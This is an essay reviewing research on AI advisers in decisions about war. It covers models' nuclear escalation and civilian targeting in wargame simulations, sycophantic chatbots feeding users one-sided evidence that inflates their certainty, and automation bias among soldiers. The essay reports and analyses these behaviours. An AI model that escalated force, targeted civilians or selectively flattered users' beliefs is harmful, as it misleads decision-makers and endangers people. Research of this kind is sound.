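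Some of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If models used nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of decisions and each decision were independent, about 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as rules that rewarded force, deadlines, and an opponent that was also escalating.

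For a government seeking advice, the inconsistency of the answers may matter more than their average. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on about a third of the prompts, no more than three runs agreed. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows considerable randomness, and a lower one might have produced more agreement. But staff who want a particular recommendation can exploit any randomness by asking again. If a model recommends force 20 percent of the time, ten attempts have an almost 90 percent chance of producing that recommendation at least once, and a leader shown only that answer would not know about the others.

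Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a sensible response to the country's circumstances or a stereotype from the training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The language of a prompt may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

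### Whether models are more hawkish than people

To show that models are more hawkish than people, researchers have to give both the same scenario. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024, and their study remains the main evidence for the claim. Payne describes its models as significantly more aggressive than the human players, while Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The scenario included no nuclear options, and the models tested are now well out of date.

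The newer experiments have no human players. Payne compares his models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That comparison is unfair because people in a wargame, like the models, face no real consequences and may attack simply to win, as in the 2006 experiment. A group of officers playing Payne's game under the same scoring rules might also use nuclear weapons often. Until someone runs that experiment, the models' high rate of nuclear use doesn't show that they would give more aggressive advice than a human staff.

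A related objection is that models escalate because they recognise that they are playing a game and treat the deaths as imaginary. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *Civilization V*, a strategy game about building an empire. In earlier games, language models had set a number from 0 to 100 that controlled how readily their side would use nuclear weapons. The researchers found 130 moments when a model had raised this number sharply or set it very high, and had 13 models replay those decisions.

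In some replays, the instructions said that this was not a game and that the model's actions had real-world effects. This change alone did not reduce escalation. The result weakens the objection that the models were treating the situation as a game, but they may still have done so, since the same instructions told the model that it governed "through the interface of Civilization V".

### How earlier decisions push models further

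In the original *Civilization V* games, the prompt included the written reasons for the previous turn's decisions. In the replays, these reasons often came from a model other than the one now making the decision. When Chen and colleagues deleted the reasons and changed nothing else, the models set the nuclear number 7.1 points lower on average, so including the reasons had made the models more inclined to escalate.

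Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how a staff's existing case for war might affect an AI adviser. A planning file normally includes the arguments that earlier meetings accepted. If a model treats those arguments as a reason to continue, its advice will reflect the staff's commitment as well as the staff's estimates. A staff could reduce this risk by giving a fresh copy of the model the evidence without the earlier conclusions. The researchers chose the replayed moments because a model had already escalated there, so the effect may be smaller in calmer situations.

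Models also accepted more civilian harm as simulated conflicts went on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and scored the civilian harm their chosen strikes would cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. Because the models were choosing how to fight, the results show little about whether they would recommend starting a war. They do show that a short test can miss behaviour that appears later, and that a government's choice of model can make a large difference.

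### Changing the instructions

Small changes to the instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran a version of Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily because it had little training against harmful answers. They scored each nation's actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version of the game ten times. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions.

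The most effective change was asking the model to first write private thoughts about how to reduce risk through de-escalation. This added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, cut the average score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response cut the score by 28 percent, and adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 percent.

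Elbaum and Panter also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it from 1 to almost zero cut the score by 48 percent. Some of the escalation in earlier studies may therefore have come from settings that suit creative writing better than military advice. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

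Two larger studies support the main finding. Chen and colleagues asked models to consider the ethical impact of decisions and reminded them of the harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians. This lowered the nuclear setting by 9.5 points on average, and the reduction was larger when they also removed the earlier reasons for escalation. In Chupilkin's 2026 experiment, the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. Researchers using very different set-ups have found that a sentence or two can make models much less willing to use force, which is strong evidence against the idea that language models are inherently inclined to use it.

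However, the effect was not reliable in every model. The ethical request had no effect on Gemma-4 and MiniMax-M2.7 in *Civilization V*. It did affect Gemini 3.5 Flash, but most of the effect disappeared when the instructions also stated that the situation was not a game. None of the changes, alone or combined, reliably ended escalation across the 13 models.

Whoever writes the prompt can also make a model more likely to recommend force. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues stated that the crisis threatened the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. Staff who already believe in the war would probably describe the danger in similar terms without intending to manipulate the model.

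Lower willingness to fight also does not imply better judgment. Elbaum and Panter's wargame did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it could not distinguish prudence from surrendering something important. In Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about alignment cut Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average rating from 26.8 to 0.06, so the model rated a war with good odds and few deaths almost the same as one with poor odds and many deaths. Leaders would soon learn to ignore such a model, even though it would never encourage a reckless attack.

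The sentence made most models rely less on the stated odds. The effect of a high probability of success, measured against the spread of each model's answers, fell by about 30 percent on average. A model that relies less on the odds gives less weight to an optimistic forecast, but also to a correct warning that the war would fail. An overconfident staff needs an adviser that checks where the estimate came from, and none of the instructions in these experiments told a model to do that.

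## How AI advice changes a user's confidence

A language model that accepts a staff's overly optimistic estimate repeats the error in its advice, and the error becomes more dangerous if reading that advice makes a leader more confident in the estimate. Several large experiments have measured how AI advice changes people's confidence. They covered political opinions, quarrels, number puzzles, logic tests and share prices, but none tested a decision to go to war.

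### How agreement can build false certainty

Suppose a president believes that a neighbour's army will collapse within a week. He asks an AI system whether he is right, and it lists the army's weaknesses. Now more confident, he asks how to occupy the capital, and then how many police the occupation will need. Both later questions assume the collapse, so the answers contain less and less that could change his mind. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar loop in a user who thinks he has found a secret pattern in stock market data, and reports a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can fall into it.

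Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a chatbot can make even a rational user overconfident. Their hypothetical user tells a chatbot what he believes, and it answers with examples that fit the belief. He assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world, so each one makes him more certain. Across many such users, each belief keeps the same share of supporters on average, so the group learns nothing while its members grow more confident. This can happen without any wishful thinking, as long as users don't know how the chatbot picks its examples.

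A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 60 percent of reports about a weak army describe weaknesses, compared with 40 percent of reports about a strong one. A leader who sees a 60 percent chance that the enemy is weak asks for evidence, and the model supplies five reports of weakness. If the model had drawn them at random, he should raise his estimate to 92 percent. But if it picked them to fit his view, it could have found five such reports about a strong army too, and his estimate should stay at 60 percent. If he would win 70 percent of wars against a weak army and 40 percent against a strong one, treating the selected reports as a random sample raises his estimated chance of victory from 58 to almost 68 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, where a settlement could survive 20 points of combined error, this error of almost 10 points would use up nearly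 half of the margin.

The leader's own wording can start the process. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched the internet for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and did not notice that this slanted the results. A language model can write a supporting argument for almost any view, whereas a search engine can only select from existing pages.

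### Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Part of the cause is a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes, including that a model may treat a stated belief as a request for examples that support it. Researchers do not yet know how much each cause contributes, so a defence ministry could not assume that retraining a model on better ratings would solve the problem.

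How sycophantic models appear depends on the test. In 2025 research that Batista and Griffiths cite, models behaved sycophantically in 58 percent of medical and mathematical cases, but only 15 percent of cases involved a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objected. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

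In the broadest recent comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 messages, each describing a decision and the way the user was leaning. They counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply. Newer models were not steadily more sycophantic than older ones, nor clearly less so. Models released since the paper came out in May 2026 may differ.

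### One-sided facts matter more than flattery

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about cats and dogs. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate some people's views and challenge others', and gave it no special instructions for a third group. The later experiments added other political topics and newer models.

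Talking to a validating chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to a challenging one made them less so. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the 2006 wargame, people with inflated self-ratings were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks, so a chatbot that raises a leader's opinion of himself might make an attack more likely even if it said nothing about the enemy. Nobody has tested whether raising self-ratings this way leads to attacks.

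The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and simple validation. The facts accounted for most of the increase in certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than its agreement or flattery did. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, according to The Decoder, a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference. If a defence ministry removed only the compliments from its software, the one-sided facts, which are more harmful, would probably remain.

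These experiments mostly show the effects of an exceptionally agreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that in Rathje and colleagues' study, the chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

Cheng and colleagues studied disputes between people, which are a little closer to war. An earlier version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes an experiment in which people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, those who received sycophantic AI responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The comparison group received less agreeable AI responses, so the experiments don't show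 how either group would have behaved without advice. The chatbot also received only one side's account of the quarrel, as a government's own software often would.

### A test of the loop, and of criticism

Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to test their theory on 557 people. Everyone saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

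| How the chatbot chose sequences | Users who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version that confirmed every guess. Most users were wrong, yet on average they finished slightly more confident than they began. In the other three versions, every sequence fitted the true rule, so a user could be misled without being told anything false. A war briefing could similarly be accurate but leave out facts that would raise doubts. But the puzzle was abstract and took most people about five minutes, while leaders have strong prior beliefs and other advisers.

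The chatbot that contradicted people lowered their confidence. More of them found the rule than with the standard chatbot, though that difference was only just statistically significant. Random sequences worked about twice as well. One reason may be that an example chosen to contradict one wrong guess can support another. The sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "numbers that rise by two" but fits "even numbers that rise in equal steps". A leader who asks only for objections to his plan may likewise miss evidence that neither he nor the critic was looking for. He might learn more by asking how strong the enemy is before revealing what he thinks.

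People may also dismiss the critic. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues considered the challenging chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased, and preferred to use the latter. In both studies, the researchers told the AI to be critical. Leaders who request criticism themselves may take it more seriously because they wanted it, or discount it because they know the model was instructed to disagree. Neither study shows which is more likely, and organised methods of using AI as a critic need separate tests.

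### Confident wording and easy answers

A model can also make its user overconfident by presenting its advice as more certain than it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea* that developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence, and that such agents understate how uncertain their recommendations are. A study of share price forecasts, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), offers some support. It found that language models extrapolated too much from recent trends, were too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow.

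Fluent writing can also make users overconfident. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check their work, especially for novices. An analyst who spends a week studying a neighbour's air defences learns which reports are old and which contradict one another. Someone who reads a polished summary may reach the same conclusion without knowing how weak the evidence is.

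Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes an experiment in which both problems may have played a part. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast the price a month ahead. Some discussed it in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

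The accuracy result depends on one share in one month, and the more optimistic group might have done better if Nvidia's price had soared. Some people may also have copied a decimal from ChatGPT without feeling more confident. The change in optimism is harder to dismiss, although that version of ChatGPT had no live market data. The comparison with discussion among colleagues may be most relevant to a leader. The researchers thought that people moderated their forecasts in discussion partly to avoid looking naive, and a leader who consults a machine instead would lose that restraint. But discussion might not provide it either in a cabinet that fears its leader.

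### When advice makes people more moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is good evidence that ordinary AI advice need not push people further toward what they already favour. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes to a standard chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

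The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, and it made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The most likely explanation is that the other 38 percent of the arguments included points that users had overlooked. The same might happen in a war cabinet, but only if the model had facts that the leader's staff had neglected or left out.

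People became more certain even as their choices became more moderate. The researchers asked how sure people were that the best choice lay within a narrow range around their own, and the standard chatbot raised this certainty by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. It did not significantly strengthen their belief that their first leaning had been right. Where accuracy also improved, some extra certainty was justified. In a decision about war, the same change could make a leader's estimate more sensible but also leave the leader too certain of it.

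The more sycophantic chatbot did not make users' choices more moderate. It raised their certainty more than the standard version did and improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues found that users preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternative in their study was a chatbot that challenged people. Users may like some agreement but dislike too much of it, which would give companies little reason to make their products much more sycophantic. A government that orders its own system could still choose to make it more sycophantic.

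### Trust in the technology itself

A leader can also become overconfident by overrating the AI, whatever it advises. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Participants solved 13 on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier group without AI, but thought they had solved 16.5. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones (77 and 82 out of 100).

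Most of the overestimate existed before the test began. Participants had expected to solve 16 problems with AI and expected the AI to solve 16.5 alone, but it averaged 13.7. Using the AI did little to correct their overestimates. A second study of 452 people produced the same pattern. It included a group without AI, and it paid participants for judging their scores accurately.

The effect does not appear in every task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment with 704 people in which those who had used AI and those who had not both slightly underestimated their scores on a final test, with no significant difference between the groups.

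The wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) show how trust in a new technology could affect a decision about using force. In them, 580 players worked in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither. The briefing gave the weapon a high probability of success but left unclear how long its effect would last. Each team planned a response to an uprising in a disputed region, and most then planned a response to a full invasion.

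No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21 percent of the teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of the teams that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Forty-three teams described plans to disable or destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans relied on the cyber weapon. Being vulnerable to a cyber weapon mostly made players more cautious about nuclear use, although some teams planned to delegate or automate the decision to launch.

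The teams with the weapon had some reason for confidence, since their briefing said it was likely to work. But the briefing described their own vulnerability in almost the same words, and players tended to take that less seriously. About 30 percent of the teams without the weapon also included one in their plans for the second crisis. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence, because nothing in their briefing said they had it. The results on nuclear use come from at most about ten teams. The game involved no AI adviser, but an AI system that seemed able to find all of an enemy's hidden missiles could create a similar temptation.

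By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival nuclear power. The researchers varied what players knew about the rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on strategy. However, these games tested how players reacted to a rival's technology, while the danger in Schneider's games came mainly from trust in one's own.

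### Whether inexperienced leaders are most exposed

Schneider argues that new leaders with little military experience are especially likely to believe an AI assessment that predicts an easy victory. She bases this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate themselves most because they cannot see their own mistakes. She reports that players with limited nuclear expertise used the cyber weapon more readily. The 2023 paper is more cautious, noting that nuclear and cyber experts used the weapon too and leaving a detailed analysis of expertise to later research.

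Fernandes and colleagues found that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared among people using AI, because even good performers overrated themselves. That conclusion depends on their statistical model, since the lowest scorers still overestimated their results by 4.5 points and the highest scorers by only 1.7 points. People with more technical knowledge of AI judged their scores slightly less accurately. Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent AI users were, if anything, more likely to moderate their choices after taking advice.

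These studies measured different kinds of experience. Knowing how a language model works may not help someone judge its claims about an enemy's army, and a general who could judge those claims may know little about the model. Schneider's argument is most plausible when a leader lacks military knowledge and nobody nearby will provide it.

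## When officers and soldiers follow or reject machine advice

An AI adviser can affect a decision about war only if people act on its advice. They may rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject its advice even where it is better than the alternative (algorithm aversion). An experiment with more than 2,000 Israeli military personnel found algorithm aversion, although critics of military AI have mostly warned of automation bias.

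*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, a president might invade because a model wrongly predicted a quick victory. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a model's list of risks leaves out the enemy's allies and the president never asks about them. An overconfident leader may be especially prone to omission, since a missing warning gives sceptical ministers no false statement to challenge. Most of the experimental evidence, however, concerns errors of commission.

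### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on their own unless an operator stops them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army taught its crews to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy taught its crews to favour human ones.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. Army guidance made automatic firing the default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to react, and critics said the training relied too much on rote drills. But in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person's approval to fire, and a person approved the target it had picked out. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human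 and technical failures that included the displays and software, so the crews' trust in the system was only part of the cause.

In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew were already fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

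*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected a correct output. The 2024 account says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. An operator who misreads a screen under stress has not decided to distrust it, so the case may show confusion more than aversion.

The Patriot and Vincennes crews all acted on the reading that pointed to an attack. The Patriot crews believed a system that reported an enemy, while the Vincennes crew missed or dismissed one that did not. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews to assume that an aircraft was hostile if time was short and it did not return the correct identification signal. Two disasters are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that what people expect to see may matter as much as how far they trust machines in general. A government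 that already expects a war might interpret its software's output in the same way.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with features partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

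People with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience combined) had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, because people who know a little about AI may think they understand it without knowing its limits.

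These figures include changes of mind when the AI was right, so they measure how much people relied on it and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. If the pattern holds for political leaders, a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might trust military software slightly more than a colleague who has never used one.

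Another result may matter more for forecasts of war, because any system that makes them will be largely unproven. People were most likely to follow a human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but they were more likely to follow an AI when the adviser was still in testing, which suggests they trusted an unproven machine more than an unproven analyst.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

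| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted as automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted automation bias when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two measures of automation bias differ because they count different rounds. The lower figures are shares of all the rounds in the comparison (20 of 516 for the cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public). But the advice was wrong only about half the time, and people could make this error only then. The higher figures come from a statistical model that covers only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. They better describe the danger once a machine has made a mistake. On either measure, the cadets made the error less than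 half as often as the public.

The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, and they concede that this cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. They write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 1,592 such rounds, which seems too many. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the public sample should contain about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind.

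The count therefore appears to include people who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and sensibly kept their answer. Even someone who guessed every time would answer wrongly and then receive correct advice in only about a quarter of rounds, far less than 45 percent. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias may largely reflect this way of counting. The comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice does not have this problem.

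It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and they seemed to pay attention to how good the adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were also volunteers from one country, more of them were men, and they were much better at identifying aircraft. The public did barely better than chance during practice, so many people had good reason to doubt themselves. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so ability probably does not explain the whole difference.

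The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. But they also argue that people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it, and people of the same age may have had considerably more of that background by 2025. Surveying a new sample of the public would show whether the gap affected the results.

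Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The findings suggest that a well-prepared group can avoid much automation bias on a simple visual task. They reveal little about older commanders or the people who advise presidents.

### Approving strikes in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic task in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*.

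*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would do heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations, but it is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests.

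Preferring the human officers was a mistake only if the machine was at least as reliable. The effect of the extra information is also hard to judge without knowing whether the recommendations were sound. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's advice, which would be an improvement. But an explanation that overcomes doubts about a good recommendation might also overcome doubts about a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

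Press reports from Gaza describe much less resistance. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that the Israeli military used AI to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel ignored a false positive rate of 10 percent. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the military's use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

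If so, the experiment and the reports from Gaza may both be accurate, because experiments on individuals cannot detect reliance that comes from orders. A soldier who decides alone may distrust the machine, but his doubts make little difference once a commander has ruled that its recommendations are good enough.

In the Israeli experiments, people who distrusted the machine approved fewer strikes, so their aversion led to restraint. The same aversion could lead to war if the machine advised against using force, for example if a general ignored a forecast of defeat because it came from a computer.

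### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied people closer to decisions about war. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful adversary. The descriptions varied in nine features, including precision, human control, casualties and regulation. Officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

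Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but which other countries had adopted the technology made no difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

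These officers apparently do not trust AI unconditionally, but the survey recorded what they said, not what they would do in a crisis. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and argues that officers apply similar considerations at every level of war. But the scenarios described a war already under way, and several of the features, such as whether the AI was part of an aircraft or a ground system, have little to do with whether to start one.

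The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest, although a death toll does not by itself show whether the machine's output was correct. The officers may have confused whether the AI was reliable with whether they approved of the results. This is a reasonable way to judge a weapon, but a leader who judged a forecast in the same way would find it more credible because he liked what it predicted.

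For *Bolts from the blue*, Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, observing their decisions instead of asking about trust. Some participants had no AI, some used it as an aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to decide. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, people hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without it.

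Whyte's results suggest that decision-support systems, because they are aids, might not provoke the caution that a fully automated system would. However, the summary does not report whether the AI's advice was right, so ordinary behaviour could mean that people were using it well or that they had stopped noticing it.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

The experiment closest to a decision to start a war found strong signs of automation bias. In an undergraduate thesis summarised in Tao, *AI-nuclear integration*, 113 people each faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

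Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. The assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Among people whose AI had seemed reliable in the earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8 percent of people without AI and 9.1 percent of those who had earlier seen the AI badly exaggerate a risk. Seeing one such failure removed the effect, even though both AI groups received the same advice in the final crisis.

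These percentages represent only about 11, 3 and 4 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also notes that no group received the same advice from a human expert, which might have swayed people just as much. If so, the experiment would show deference to advisers of any kind, and replacing the AI with a confident human expert would not reduce it.

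Still, four good assessments gave participants who followed the AI little reason to trust it so much. An adviser that was right half the time would be right four times in a row once in every 16 attempts. Tao thinks the bias could be smaller in a real crisis, because leaders would be more careful and more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because they would be under more stress, might have years of good experience with the system and could not read through the thousands of indicators behind its answer.

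As with the Soviet VRYAN model, the danger in this experiment came from fear of attack and not from excessive hope of victory.

### From choosing targets to choosing war

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes to decide. A government planning an invasion usually has weeks or months, enough time to question a forecast and ask other experts. Haste and stress tend to increase automation bias, so the bias is probably less of a risk in a planned war than in missile defence. A government that believes an enemy is about to attack has much less time, and its situation is closer to Tao's experiment.

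High stakes may also make leaders more sceptical. The Israeli participants distrusted the machine most when a strike would do heavy collateral damage, and a war normally does far more harm than a single strike. But the Patriot and Vincennes crews also made life-and-death decisions, and the danger to themselves gave them a reason to fire quickly. A leader who fears that waiting would be fatal might likewise follow an alarming forecast because the stakes are high.

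Targeting decisions and decisions to go to war differ most in the feedback people get. Targeting staff see many recommendations and can learn how often the machine is wrong, although they may not always find out whom a strike killed. Leaders rarely decide whether to go to war more than a few times. A leader may not see his forecasting system fail until he has started a war on its advice, so he would lack the early experience of failure that protected people in Tao's experiment.

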